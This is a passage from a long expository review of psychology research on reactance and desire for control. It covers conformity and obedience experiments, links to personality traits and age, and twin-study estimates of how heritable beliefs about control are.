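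Burger's three experiments on conformity come closer to reactance. In the first, which used the editorial about college athletes, students high in desire for control agreed with the writer less when they saw the survey figures (16.4) than when they didn't (20.8), as if they had backed away from the majority, but this drop was not statistically reliable. Among students who saw the figures, those high and low in desire for control differed reliably, and no other two groups did. The experiment is good evidence that students high and low in desire for control responded differently to a majority, but weaker evidence that either group rebelled against it.

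For the other two experiments, Burger chose ten newspaper cartoons that a group of students had found particularly unfunny. In the second experiment, 40 students rated the cartoons from 1 to 100. Some rated them alone, and others rated them aloud with three of Burger's assistants, who were posing as volunteers. Each group drew slips to decide the order of speaking, but every slip had a 4 on it, so the real volunteer always spoke last, after hearing three ratings that averaged about 70.

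Students low in desire for control rated the cartoons an average of 43.7 when alone and 73.2 in the group, a difference of almost 30 points. Students high in desire for control rated them an average of 49.3 when alone and about 12 points higher in the group, but this increase was not statistically reliable. The difference between the two sets of students was clearer for the first five cartoons than for the last five.

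Perhaps simply being with others made the cartoons seem funnier, and affected some students more than others. To test this, Burger ran a third experiment with 55 students and added a condition in which the three confederates gave low ratings, averaging about 19.

| Average rating by the student | High desire for control | Low desire for control |
|---|---|---|
| Others found the cartoons funny | 64.8 | 70.8 |
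| Student rated them alone | 49.0 | 46.1 |
| Others found them unfunny | 27.8 | 20.5 |

The presence of others alone can't explain this, because ratings fell when the others were unimpressed. Students low in desire for control again followed the group more closely. Their ratings differed by 50 points between the top and bottom rows, compared with 37 for students high in desire for control.

A difference of 37 points is still a lot of conformity. Students high in desire for control moved towards the group in both cartoon experiments. A strongly reactant person should move away from it, as the Duke students did when someone ordered them to argue for their own opinion. These results fit a weaker tendency to conform better than they fit reactance. Burger also points out that people low in desire for control may find it comforting to be part of the crowd, or may want to avoid the responsibility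 of disagreeing. If this explains the results, the scale partly measures how much people like to fit in.

It is also unclear whether the students found the cartoons funnier or just learned from the others what counts as a 60. Burger thought that using the numbers differently was unlikely to fully explain a gap as large as 50 points. Even if it did, he added, it would mean that students low in desire for control more readily let other people set their standards.

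### Obeying an order

Agreeing with strangers about a cartoon is different from obeying someone in charge. The best-known research on obedience is Stanley Milgram's, from the 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to increase the voltage each time. The shocks were fake, and the person receiving them was an actor. In one version, the actor first demanded to be let out at 150 volts. Of the 40 participants, 33 went past this point, and 26 of these continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

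Burger repeated part of this version in 2006 and published the results in 2009 as *Replicating Milgram*. He stopped each session once the participant had refused or shown readiness to continue after 150 volts, to spare participants the severe stress that Milgram's had experienced. Burger argued that this was a reasonable point to measure obedience because most of Milgram's participants who passed it continued to the maximum voltage. His participants had also filled in the Desirability of Control Scale and a measure of empathy.

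In the basic condition, 28 of the 40 participants (70%) were ready to continue past 150 volts. The 12 who refused had a higher average desire for control than the rest. In a second condition, 30 other participants first watched someone else, secretly working with the experimenter, refuse to go on at 90 volts. Nineteen of them (63%) were still ready to continue, and desire for control did not reliably distinguish them from those who refused. Empathy scores did not distinguish the two groups in either condition.

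The finding for desire for control is therefore one positive result among four comparisons, and it depends on the scores of 12 people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Only slightly more people refused in the second condition, which is evidence against the explanation that seeing somebody refuse made refusing easier for everyone, so that a strong desire for control was no longer needed.

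People low in desire for control may be somewhat more obedient, but this evidence is weak, and it doesn't mean that people high in it refuse orders. Even if all 12 refusers in the basic condition had come from the top half of the scores, eight of the 20 people in that half would still have been ready to give the next shock. The experimenter's authority affected people across the range of scores.

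### Low desire for control is not helplessness

Burger and Cooper described people low in desire for control as generally passive and indecisive, and thought they might prefer others to make many of their daily decisions. A low desire for control differs from helplessness, which is closer to a belief. In what psychologists call learned helplessness, people who repeatedly face events they can't affect may stop trying, even when trying would work. That sounds more like Daniel, who wants control, than Helen, who could have it but would rather not.

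The evidence partly supports this distinction. In McCutcheon's first group, desire for control correlated with feelings of powerlessness at only −.21, so low scorers were only slightly more likely to feel powerless. Burger had earlier found that people high in desire for control were more susceptible to learned helplessness, probably because losing control upsets them more. The students who wanted control and lost the early coin tosses were pessimistic, which fits this explanation. Burger's work also suggests that people high in desire for control are more susceptible to depression, but other researchers have linked low desire for control to more depressive symptoms.

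Some of this disagreement may come from treating all low scorers alike. One person may leave decisions to others because she trusts them and would rather spend her time on other things, while another may have stopped wanting control after years of failing to get it. Both could give the same answers to all 20 items, although only the second has anything like learned helplessness.

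## How both traits vary with personality and age

A person's score for reactance or desire for control may partly reflect broader traits that psychologists already measure, usually the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress) and openness to experience. If Ruth resents the lunch rule because she is generally disagreeable, a study of the genetics of reactance may mostly be studying the genetics of agreeableness. Age also matters because premise 1 requires a stable disposition, and a score that changes a lot between 18 and 40 is stable only in a limited sense.

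### Reactance and the Big Five

Agreeable people, who tend to be kind, trusting and cooperative, score lower on reactance scales. In *Reactance and personality*, Moreira, Inman and Cloninger (2021) report a correlation of −.47 from earlier research. The correlations with neuroticism (.14) and openness (.19) are much weaker. Yost and Finney also found that reactant people were less conscientious, less inclined to conform and more entitled. Waris and colleagues found the same links with agreeableness and conscientiousness in Finland.

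A correlation of −.47 means that agreeableness accounts for about 22% of the variance in reactance. If the correlation is uncorrected for measurement error and both questionnaires have a reliability of .80, the true overlap would be about 35%. Even then, most of the variance in reactance would be unrelated to agreeableness.

Each Big Five trait has narrower components, called facets, and one facet of agreeableness is compliance. Part of the overlap is almost true by definition, because questions about compliance and questions about resisting influence cover nearly the same ground. Moreira and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Seemann and colleagues, which found that reactant people were low in compliance and straightforwardness, and high in assertiveness, excitement-seeking and openness to ideas. The correlation with low compliance is no evidence that reactant people are generally unkind.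 Ruth could be generous and trusting with her friends and still score low on compliance.

Anger may explain more of the overlap. At least four of the 11 Hong items in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* mention anger, irritation or frustration. One is "It irritates me when someone points out things which are obvious to me", and a short-tempered person could agree with it without caring much about freedom. Agreeable people seem to get less angry. *Hostile and energetic* reports that low agreeableness predicts anger. *Individual differences in emotional reactivity*, a 2026 review, concludes that agreeable people feel anger less intensely and that their negative emotions pass sooner, although both conclusions rest on one study. Reactance might therefore correlate with low agreeableness largely because disagreeable people are angrier and the Hong scale has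 several items about anger.

*Tendency to Conform*, a survey of 423 undergraduates, reports the expected negative correlation between the Therapeutic Reactance Scale and a new measure of conformity, but it was only moderate. This suggests that reactance is not simply the opposite of conformity. People can fail to conform without resisting anything, for example because they haven't noticed what others are doing.

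Another possible reason for the link with entitlement is that entitled people believe they have more freedoms than others do, such as a right to the best parking space, and so see more threats to them. Two people could then react equally strongly to each threat but have very different reactance scores.

### Temperament and character

Moreira and colleagues studied combinations of traits instead of single ones. They gave 1,837 pupils aged 12 to 18, at six schools in northern Portugal, the Hong scale, the Therapeutic Reactance Scale and a long personality questionnaire based on Cloninger's theory. The theory separates temperament (automatic emotional reactions and habits) from character (the goals and values people develop). Temperament has four dimensions: novelty seeking, harm avoidance (fearfulness), reward dependence (roughly, sentimental attachment) and persistence.

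The researchers used a statistical method to sort the pupils by temperament into five groups. The 53 "adventurous" pupils, who were very high in novelty seeking and low in persistence and fearfulness, were the most reactant. The 117 "extreme-steady" pupils, who were low in novelty seeking and high in persistence, were the least reactant. Reactance mostly rose with novelty seeking, but of two other groups with similar levels of novelty seeking, one was clearly more reactant, especially in what its members said.

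The researchers also sorted the pupils into seven groups by character, and then into three broad groups by both temperament and character. The table shows how much of the variance in reactance each grouping accounted for, after adjusting for age and sex. Behavioural reactance includes doing the opposite of what one is told, and verbal reactance includes questioning authority.

| Pupils grouped by | Hong scale | Behavioural reactance | Verbal reactance |
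|---|---|---|---|
| Temperament (5 groups) | 16% | 21% | 8% |
| Character (7 groups) | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| Both (3 groups) | 7% | 13% | less than 1% |

Temperament mattered more than character, but even the largest figure leaves about four-fifths of the variance unexplained. (The bottom row is lower than the top one partly because sorting people into only three groups discards a lot of information.)

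Moreira and colleagues conclude that trait reactance expresses a maladaptive personality. This conclusion fits behavioural reactance much better than verbal reactance. Pupils with what the theory counts as the healthiest character were less likely than apathetic pupils to do the opposite of what they were told, but they scored slightly higher on verbal reactance. This may be because a pupil who can control her temper and argue well would rather tell the teacher why a rule is silly than break it.

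The paper also describes temperament as heritable and reactance as varying with it, but the researchers only compared questionnaires that the same pupils filled in at one time. They did not study genes or relatives, so their findings are not genetic evidence for premise 2. They describe people high in novelty seeking as quick-tempered, so the anger items in the Hong scale may again account for some of the relationship between novelty seeking and reactance.

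These findings fit a blend of low agreeableness, anger and independence at least as well as they fit a single trait. Earlier research that Moreira and colleagues cite links reactance to independence, aggression, dominance and low tolerance. A blend would produce roughly this pattern, but so might a single strong dislike of being controlled, since a person who feels pushed around all day will probably be angry and uncooperative. Correlations between questionnaires are a poor way to tell these explanations apart. Researchers could instead measure anger, agreeableness and reactance in the same people, take a freedom away from them, and check whether reactance scores help predict who resists after accounting for anger and agreeableness.

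### Desire for control has a different profile

The personality of people who want control is quite different. Myles, Connolly and Stanulewicz (2020) surveyed 350 people, mostly students, through Durham University's social media pages for *The Mediating Role of Perceived Control and Desire for Control*. MacIntyre and MacKay (2019) surveyed 196 undergraduates at Cape Breton University in Canada for *Desire for control and personality as predictors of three communication traits*. Both studies used Burger and Cooper's scale.

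| Correlation with | Trait reactance | Desire for control, Durham | Desire for control, Cape Breton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −.47 | −.07 | −.05 |
| Conscientiousness | negative | .38 | .23 |
| Extraversion | differs by facet | .37 | .30 |
| Neuroticism | .14 | −.18 | −.22 |
| Openness | .19 | not included | .11 |

Reactance and desire for control have opposite relationships with conscientiousness and neuroticism. For example, people with a high desire for control tend to be more conscientious, while highly reactant people tend to be less so. If one disposition produced both scores, their correlations with other traits should be more alike. The two traits could still share a component, but the differences in the table are a good reason not to assume that a finding about one applies to the other.

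The figures for agreeableness are slightly misleading, though. Agreeable people also tend to be conscientious, and conscientious people tend to want control, so the two effects partly cancel out. Based on the published correlations in both samples, someone one standard deviation higher in agreeableness would be expected to score about a fifth of a standard deviation lower in desire for control than someone who is alike on the other broad traits. Low agreeableness may therefore be part of both reactance and desire for control, though a much smaller part of desire for control.

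The same correlations imply that the Big Five traits together account for about 28% of the variance in desire for control at Durham and 18% at Cape Breton. Measurement error, estimated from the scale's internal consistency, accounts for another 20% and 26%, respectively. That leaves a little over half of the variance in each sample unexplained, though the true share is probably smaller because the Big Five questionnaires also contain measurement error.

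A rough calculation for reactance gives a similar result. If agreeableness, neuroticism and openness were unrelated to each other, they would together account for about 28% of its variance, and conscientiousness would probably add a little. So both reactance and desire for control have a substantial part that the Big Five don't capture. This part isn't necessarily a drive, since it could also include narrow habits and preferences, such as liking to be the one at the wheel of a car.

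MacIntyre and MacKay tested whether desire for control could improve predictions about students' public speaking beyond those based on the Big Five. They chose public speaking because it gives people a chance to influence an audience. The Big Five explained about 41% of the variance in students' willingness to speak in public, and desire for control explained another 3.5%. For how competent students felt as speakers, the Big Five explained about 39% and desire for control added 3.2%. Desire for control did not improve the prediction of how anxious they felt. The two positive results largely overlap, because willingness and perceived competence correlated at .84. Desire for control appears to capture something the Big Five does not, but it improved the predictions only slightly for these students.

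### Differences by age and sex

*Psychological Reactance* (Hong, 1994) analysed questionnaires from 1,717 Australians aged 18 to 40. Reactance tended to fall with age. Men and women did not differ significantly overall, but the relationship between age and reactance differed by sex.

Woller, Buboltz and Loveland (2007), in *Psychological reactance*, examined differences by age, ethnicity and sex. According to *Reactance* (2017), a chapter in an online textbook on motivation and emotion, they found that younger and older participants were more reactant than middle-aged ones, and men were more reactant than women. However, the participants were undergraduates, and people who start a degree late in life may be unusual for their age, perhaps unusually unwilling to do what others expect of them. The higher scores among older students are therefore weak evidence about older people in general.

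Reactance may rise during adolescence before it falls. Among the Portuguese pupils, age correlated at .14 with scores on the Hong scale and accounted for only about 2% of their variance. But if the increase was steady, the average 18-year-old scored about 3.6 points higher than the average 12-year-old on a scale from 14 to 70, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation.

Together, these studies suggest that reactance rises through adolescence, peaks around the end of it and declines towards middle age. This is plausible, but none of the studies measured the same people at both 15 and 35. The pattern comes from combining data on Portuguese teenagers with data on Australian adults who answered a questionnaire about 25 years earlier.

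Sex differences in reactance look small or inconsistent. In Portugal, sex was almost unrelated to scores on either reactance scale, which fits Hong's findings better than those of Woller and colleagues. For locus of control, Feingold (1994), in *Gender Differences in Personality*, combined decades of research and found no noteworthy difference between men and women, although men were more assertive. Wade (1996), in *An examination of locus of control/fatalism for Blacks, Whites, boys, and girls*, tested adolescents twice, two years apart. Girls had a more external locus than boys only in late adolescence, while Black adolescents had a more external locus than white adolescents both times. These differences need not reflect a difference in an innate drive, because some of the teenagers may have been judging correctly how far their own efforts would get them.

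### Ageing, generation and wording

An age difference in a survey can have several causes. Suppose that 18-year-olds average 45 on the Hong scale and 40-year-olds average 41. People may become less reactant with age. Or the 40-year-olds may always have scored 41 because they grew up in a different period, perhaps with stricter parents and schools. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations, because everyone who is 22 years older was also born 22 years earlier.

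Gerstorf (2019) found that current generations of older adults believe they have more internal control, and feel fewer external constraints, than earlier generations did. Differences in education, health, cognitive ability and social life accounted for a sizable part of the change. Genes barely change in a few decades, so the causes must be mostly environmental. Differences within a generation can still be genetic. Average height, for example, has risen in many countries because of better food and health, but differences in height between people of the same age remain highly heritable.

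The third possibility is that the items mean different things at different ages. When answering the Hong item about wanting to do something because it is prohibited, a 15-year-old may think of a curfew or a phone ban. A 75-year-old may struggle to think of anything recently prohibited and choose a low number for that reason. The two could be equally reactant and still get different scores. Similarly, when answering "I often follow the suggestions of others" in the Therapeutic Reactance Scale, a teenager may be thinking of her parents and a pensioner of his doctor.

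Researchers can test whether people of different ages with the same overall level of a trait answer each item the same way. Without this test, a fall in reactance scores with age could simply reflect people receiving fewer orders. Receiving fewer orders would also explain some of the difference between students and people in their thirties, since many adults have more say over their own time than they had at school.

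A person's circumstances may also change the disposition itself. Moreira and colleagues cite a 2015 study linking controlling parenting to greater proneness to reactance in adolescents. This correlation within families is consistent with several explanations. Controlling parents may make their children more reactant by frustrating the children's wish for autonomy. Defiant children may provoke stricter parenting. Parents who like to be in charge may also pass on genes that make their children dislike being managed.

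### Following the same people

Researchers can rule out differences between generations by testing the same people again years later. They can then check whether the average score is stable and whether people keep their positions relative to each other. If everyone's score fell by five points in ten years, the average would change, but the old and new scores would correlate perfectly. If Ruth and Daniel swapped scores, the average would stay the same although both of them had changed. Premise 1 mainly requires people to keep their relative positions.

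The longest follow-up of desire for control is a ten-year study that Burger and Solano published in 1994. Myles and colleagues cite it as evidence that scores are relatively stable, but "relatively stable" could describe quite different results. Scores taken only six weeks apart correlated at .75, so even a person whose desire for control never changed would not get identical scores. If scores ten years apart correlated at .60, dividing by .75 would suggest a correlation of about .80 between the underlying levels. If they correlated at .40, the corrected figure would be about .53, and many people's levels would have changed considerably relative to other people's. MacIntyre and MacKay cite the same study among those that found a relationship between desire for control and gender.

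Locus of control also seems fairly stable in adults, at least over a few years. Researchers who followed Australians for about four years found that radical changes were unlikely, and that events affecting jobs or health did little to explain the changes that did occur.

The breadth of the questions may explain this. Lachman and Weaver point out that age differences in the sense of control vary between areas of life, and that general measures had usually shown smaller differences than specific ones. They cite a three-year study in which changes in self-efficacy also depended on the area. Gains in one area can cancel out losses in another. Daniel could become confident about influencing his manager while his health gets worse, and still answer questions about life in general as he did before.

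The evidence is weakest for reactance. Scores on the Hong scale are consistent over two weeks, but the age studies described here compared different people at each age, so they provide little evidence about whether a defiant 15-year-old will be defiant at 40. Longitudinal research on related traits makes some change likely. Moreira and colleagues cite studies in which conscientiousness, extraversion and openness fell in early adolescence and later recovered, and another in which parents rated their children as more impulsive and rebellious between 12 and 14. If reactance is partly a blend of such traits, its average could change as they do even if a separate dislike of being controlled stayed the same.

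### Could the change itself be innate?

A score that changes with age and circumstances could still reflect something innate, because innate traits can change on a schedule. Puberty, for example, doesn't have to be learned. A built-in drive for independence might likewise strengthen in the teenage years, when young people prepare to leave their parents. The innate level would then vary with age, and an engineer who wanted to copy it would have to choose which age to copy.

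The results of a 1974 experiment by Allen and Allen, described in Intropsych's *psychological reactance*, could be a sign of such a schedule. Children ranked five toys by how much they liked them, then ranked them again about three minutes later with one of the toys forbidden. Preschoolers liked the forbidden toy less than before, while fourth graders, who are usually nine or ten, liked it more. A drive may have matured between those ages, but the older children had also spent several years at school, where they could have learned that adults often forbid things because they are fun. The preschoolers may have wanted the toy just as much at first, then consoled themselves by deciding it wasn't very good.

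Comparing societies would help separate these explanations. If reactance peaked at about the same age in every society studied, including those where teenagers already work and raise children, an innate schedule would be more likely. If it peaked at whatever age young people had the most rules to follow, experience would be the better explanation.

Scores could change with age even if the underlying drive stayed the same, because people learn which orders are worth resisting and often arrange their lives to receive fewer of them. For example, a woman of 60 may dislike being told what to do as much as she did at 25, but score lower because she now runs the office and takes fewer orders.

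## Twin and adoption estimates for locus of control and perceived control

Premise 2 is that differences in the disposition to resist control are substantially genetic. The twin studies described here measured people's beliefs about control instead, but they are still worth examining closely because most heritability estimates for personality come from the same method and share its weaknesses.

### How twin studies separate genes from environment

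Identical twins develop from one fertilised egg and have practically the same DNA. Fraternal twins develop from two eggs and, like other siblings, share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time. If identical twins are more alike in a trait than fraternal twins, genes are a likely reason.

The standard method splits the variance in a trait into three parts. The genetic part is the heritability, *h*². The shared environment, *c*², covers environmental influences that make twins who grow up together alike, such as their parents' income, and the non-shared environment, *e*², covers those that make them differ, such as an illness that only one twin had. Measurement error also counts as non-shared, because a careless answer from one twin makes the pair look less alike.

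Identical twins have all the genetic effects and all of the shared environment in common. Fraternal twins have half of the genetic effects in common, provided that these effects simply add up, and the method assumes that they share just as much of their environment. The expected correlations are therefore

*r*MZ = *h*² + *c*²

*r*DZ = ½*h*² + *c*²

where MZ stands for monozygotic (identical) and DZ for dizygotic (fraternal). Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ½*h*². Rearranging gives the formulas named after the geneticist Douglas Falconer:

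*h*² = 2(*r*MZ − *r*DZ)

*c*² = 2*r*DZ − *r*MZ

*e*² = 1 − *r*MZ

Littvay, Weith and Dawes (2011), in *Sense of Control and Voting*, analysed 348 identical and 329 same-sex fraternal twin pairs from a large American survey from the mid-1990s. The survey's organisers found twins by calling about 50,000 random telephone numbers and asking whether anyone in the family had a twin. The twins rated 12 statements about their sense of control, such as "Other people determine most of what I can and cannot do". Their scores correlated at .475 in identical pairs and .238 in fraternal pairs, which gives a heritability of 2(.475 − .238), or .47. The shared environment accounts for .001 of the variance and the non-shared environment for about .53.

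Researchers now usually fit a statistical model instead of using the formulas, partly because a model also gives margins of error. Littvay and colleagues got the same heritability estimate with a model, with a 95% confidence interval from .35 to .59.

Families can have an influence even when the estimate for shared environment is zero. If strict parents left one twin feeling powerless and made the other determined to get her own way, their effect would count as non-shared environment.

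### When the formula gives an impossible answer

The formulas work less well on the largest of these studies. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on the Relationship between Flow Proneness* (Mosing, Pedersen and colleagues, 2012) used a survey of Swedish twins aged 51 to 66, including 3,375 complete pairs. The twins answered a 12-item version of Rotter's locus of control scale.

The correlation was close to .30 for identical twins. For fraternal twins it was about .10, ranging from .06 to .12 between pairs of brothers, pairs of sisters and mixed pairs. Falconer's formulas then give

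*h*² = 2(.30 − .10) = .40

*c*² = .20 − .30 = −.10

*e*² = 1 − .30 = .70

A negative share of the variance is impossible, and the heritability estimate of 40% can't be right either. Identical twins share all their genetic effects, so if genes accounted for 40% of the variance, the twins should correlate at .40 or more, but they correlated at only .30.

The problem probably lies in the assumption that genetic effects simply add up. Suppose a woman has an unusually strong sense of control only because she carries a particular combination of three rare variants, each inherited from one parent. Her identical twin has all three. A fraternal twin has an even chance of inheriting each variant, but only a one-in-eight chance of inheriting all three. When combinations matter, fraternal twins are less than half as alike as identical twins, which is the Swedish pattern.

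Geneticists call such effects non-additive. The simplest kind is dominance, where the effect of one copy of a gene depends on the other copy. Fraternal twins have on average only a quarter of dominance effects in common. If *a*² is the additive share of the variance and *d*² the share due to dominance, and the shared environment is zero, then

.30 = *a*² + *d*²

.10 = ½*a*² + ¼*d*²

The solution is *a*² = .10 for additive genetic effects and *d*² = .20 for dominance effects. Their sum, .30, matches the correlation for identical twins and the heritability that Mosing and colleagues published. Falconer's formula gave .40 because it counts dominance effects one and a half times.

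The total is much more secure than the split. If the fraternal correlation were .12 instead of .10, the additive share would rise to .18 and the dominance share would fall to .12. Mosing and colleagues couldn't separate the two reliably either. They analysed locus of control together with two other traits, and a model with only additive effects fitted significantly worse than one that allowed dominance as well. A model with dominance and no additive effects fitted well, but they rejected it as biologically implausible and estimated only the total. Their figure of .30 is therefore a broad-sense heritability, and the narrow-sense figure could be much lower. (A later section discusses what non-additive effects would mean for an innate setting.)

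Non-additive effects also appear outside this sample and in relatives other than twins. *Comparing the biological and cultural inheritance of personality* uses correlations for 80 kinds of biological and social relationship and reports that both additive and dominance effects contribute to differences in personality and social attitudes.

The Swedish study also measured behavioural inhibition (fearfulness in new situations) and flow proneness (a tendency to become absorbed in demanding tasks). People with an internal locus of control were slightly less inhibited (a correlation of .23), and the published figures imply that genes affecting both traits account for about two-thirds of this link. About 22% of the genetic variance in locus of control was shared with the other two traits. Some of the genes that lead people to say they control their own lives may therefore simply make them less afraid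 of new situations.

### Do identical twins have more similar environments?

The twin method assumes that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' environments in ways that affect the trait (the equal-environments assumption). Critics object that parents dress identical twins alike and that friends treat them as a unit. If this treatment makes identical twins' beliefs more similar, researchers using the method will wrongly attribute the added similarity to genes.

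If all the genetic effects are additive and being treated alike adds *s* to the correlation between identical twins, the Swedish correlations give .30 = *a*² + *s* and .10 = ½*a*². The heritability is then .20 and *s* is .10. This explanation fits the two correlations exactly as well as dominance does, but gives a heritability a third lower.

Littvay and colleagues reply that critics rarely say which part of the environment is supposed to matter or how it would affect the trait. Wearing the same clothes or sharing a bedroom as children probably has little effect on whether adults feel in control of their lives. Researchers can also measure a suspected difference in treatment and correct for it, but Littvay and colleagues found no study in which this confirmed a violation of the equal environments assumption.

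This answers the point about clothes and bedrooms well, but it is less convincing about twins' influence on each other, which is harder to measure. Identical twin sisters who speak every evening may gradually adopt the same view of how much effort pays off. But if they speak so often because their similar temperaments make them get on well, the extra contact is partly a result of their genes.

DNA studies are another reason to suspect that twin estimates are too high. Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five personality* describes research in which common genetic variants accounted for roughly 5% to 15% of the differences in personality, far less than twin studies suggest. Michel Nivard, one of the researchers, said that such studies may miss very rare variants, but also that twins may rate their personalities as similar for reasons unrelated to genetics.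 DNA studies generally leave out non-additive effects too. If most of the genetic influence on locus of control were non-additive, they could find very little of it even if the twin estimate was correct.

### Twins who grew up apart

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying twins raised by different families. If the families were unrelated and the twins never met, identical twins would share only their genes and whatever happened before they were separated. Their correlation would then estimate broad-sense heritability without any doubling. Comparing them with identical twins who grew up together would show how much difference a shared home makes.

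Twins who grew up apart are rare. *Personality similarity in twins reared apart and together* (1988) had only 44 identical and 27 fraternal pairs of them. In the Swedish Adoption/Twin Study of Aging, 351 such pairs answered the first questionnaire in 1984, along with 407 pairs who grew up together and matched them in sex, age and county of birth (Pedersen, McClearn and colleagues, *The Swedish Adoption Twin Study of Aging*, 1991). An earlier paper by Pedersen gives the average age as 58.6.

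The locus of control questions formed three scales, which Pedersen and others had analysed in 1989. The life direction and misfortunes scales had heritabilities of .28 and .35, with no effect of shared environment. The luck scale, by contrast, had a heritability of zero, and the home in which the twins grew up accounted for 31% of the variance. People in these families seem to have picked up their beliefs about luck at home, although Pedersen and colleagues add that other shared experiences, such as contact between the twins as adults, could also explain the result.

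Locus of control may therefore not be a single trait genetically. A total score that combines beliefs about luck with beliefs about directing one's own life would have a heritability between those of the two kinds of belief. It would obscure the difference between them, just as Ruth's and Omar's equal reactance scores obscured their different tendencies.

The study may also help explain the low fraternal correlations. For life direction and misfortunes, the estimated genetic effects were entirely additive. Across the personality measures as a whole, Pedersen and colleagues found signs that growing up together makes identical twins more alike than their genes alone would, which can look like non-additive genetic variance in a standard twin study. Extraversion, however, showed some non-additive effects even in twins who grew up apart. These findings make the lower heritability of .20 for the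 Mosing sample a serious possibility, but the older study used different scales and far fewer pairs. With 99 identical pairs who grew up apart, a correlation of .30 has a margin of error of about .18 either way.

The separation was often incomplete. About half of the pairs were separated in their first year and 82% by their fifth birthday, but some stayed together until age ten. Some twins never met, while others went to the same school. More contact could make twins more alike and inflate the heritability estimate. Pedersen and colleagues found that the number of years apart had only a small effect on personality scores, mainly in identical twins.

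### Measurement error and the choice of questionnaire

Random error in a questionnaire lowers the heritability, because it counts as non-shared environment. To correct for this, researchers can divide the heritability by the scale's reliability. The American sense of control scale had an internal consistency of .85, so its heritability becomes

.47 / .85 = .55.

The total scale had two subscales. Mastery, the belief that one can do what one sets one's mind to, had a heritability of .37, and perceived constraints, the belief that obstacles and other people get in the way, had a heritability of .42. Both estimates are lower than the total's, but correcting for internal consistency raises them to .53 and .49, close to the .55 for the whole scale. Mastery has only four items and an internal consistency of .70, so its low uncorrected figure is probably due to the short questionnaire. The corrections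 may still be too small, because internal consistency doesn't account for a bad mood that affects every answer on a particular day.

The choice of questionnaire can matter far more. Johnson and Krueger (2005), in *Higher Perceived Life Control Decreases Genetic Variance in Physical Health*, studied 719 same-sex twin pairs from the same American survey. They used ratings from 0 to 10 of how much control people had over their health, work, finances, marriage and other parts of their lives, instead of the 12 statements. Identical twins correlated at .33 and fraternal twins at .28. Falconer's formulas give a heritability of .10 and a shared environment of .23.

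Unreliability can't explain this, because correcting for the scale's internal consistency of .73 raises the heritability only to .14. Chance might explain some of it. With this many pairs, the true heritability could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about .37, which just overlaps the interval for the 12 statements. The questions also cover different things. Someone who rates control over her finances as 2 may be correctly reporting that she has no savings, while "I can do just about anything I really set my mind to" is about her general outlook. A heritability estimate for perceived control therefore depends heavily on whether the questions are about outlook or circumstances.

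A study of adult women from Virginia's twin registry also gave a low estimate. Bullers and Prescott (2001), in *An Exploration of the Independent Contributions of Genetics, Shared Environment, Specific Environment*, found that genes and shared environment had modest effects on perceived control and that non-shared influences accounted for most of the variance. Waaktaar and Torgersen (2013), in *Self-Efficacy Is Mainly Genetic, Not Learned*, give the heritability in Bullers and Prescott's study as about 16%. Bullers and Prescott also found that a woman's perceived control was related to her education, income, marriage quality and whether she was a single parent, circumstances that often differ between adult sisters.

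Two other studies add only a little evidence. Miller and Rose studied twins and their families in 1982 using Rotter's scale. Mosing and colleagues describe the study as very small and put its heritability estimate at about .30. In *Health locus of control in late life*, Johansson, Grant and colleagues (2001) asked 71 identical and 70 same-sex fraternal pairs aged 80 and over what they thought determined their health. Twins resembled each other in the beliefs that chance and powerful people such as doctors determine it, but not in the belief that their own actions do. The resemblance in beliefs about chance apparently came from shared environment. For beliefs about powerful people, the researchers couldn't separate genetic from environmental causes.

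If the true correlations in this age group were .30 and .10, as in the larger Swedish study, a study of this size would have about a 25% chance of finding a significant difference between them and about a 70% chance of detecting the .30 correlation. The lack of any resemblance in the first belief is therefore mild evidence that genes matter less for it at that age, or that beliefs about health differ from beliefs about life in general.

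### Why one estimate reaches 75%

The highest estimate comes from Waaktaar and Torgersen's study of 1,394 pairs of Norwegian teenage twins. It measured self-efficacy, the belief that one can accomplish what one sets out to do. The twins, their mothers and their fathers each rated how well the twins could do 12 things related to schoolwork, social life and self-control.

Heritability was about one-half based on the teenagers' own ratings, similar to the American figure for sense of control, and .72 based on the fathers' ratings. The researchers estimated a common factor, representing what the three sets of ratings shared, and found that genes accounted for 75% of its variance.

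Using several raters removes some measurement error, because a girl's parents are unlikely to misread a question in the same way she does. But this accounts for only part of the increase. The teenagers' ratings had an internal consistency of .79, and correcting a heritability of .50 for this (.50/.79) gives only .63.

The 75% also describes a common factor that is much closer to how mothers see their children than to how the teenagers see themselves. The published results imply that this factor accounts for about three-quarters of the variance in the mothers' ratings, but only about a fifth of the variance in the twins' own. Mothers can observe whether their children finish their homework, but not whether they believe they could. If both parents exaggerate how alike their identical twins are, the common factor will also look more genetic.

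One-half is the better figure for comparison with the other studies, which all used people's own answers. The 75% may still be a reasonable estimate for what parents observe, such as how capably a teenager behaves.

A high heritability can't establish that self-efficacy is "Not Learned", as the paper's title says. Suppose two identical twins find maths easy, do well in tests year after year, and come to believe they can solve most problems. Each has learned the belief from experience, but the twin method counts their similarity as genetic because their genes led them both to similar experiences. Pedersen and colleagues report evidence that genes can affect experiences in this way. In the Swedish study of ageing, genes influenced how many controllable life events people reported, but had little or no influence on how many uncontrollable ones they reported.

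### The estimates by age

The table lists the studies from the youngest twins to the oldest, with Miller and Rose at the end. None of the figures are corrected for measurement error.

| Study | Twins | Measure | Genetic | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waaktaar and Torgersen | 1,394 Norwegian pairs, teenagers | Self-efficacy, own ratings | about .50 | none | about .50 |
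| Same study | Same pairs | Self-efficacy, common factor for three raters | .75 | none | .25 |
| Littvay and colleagues | 677 US pairs, 25 to 75 | Sense of control, 12 statements | .47 | none | .53 |
| Johnson and Krueger | 719 US pairs, 25 to 74 | Control over eight areas of life | about .10 | about .23 | .67 |
| Bullers and Prescott | Adult women in Virginia | Perceived control | about .16 | modest | most of it |
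| Mosing and colleagues | 3,375 Swedish pairs, 51 to 66 | Locus of control, 12 items | .30 | none | .70 |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Up to 758 Swedish pairs, mostly over 50 | Life direction | .28 | none | .72 |
| Same study | Same pairs | Misfortunes | .35 | none | .65 |
| Same study | Same pairs | Luck | none | .31 | .69 |
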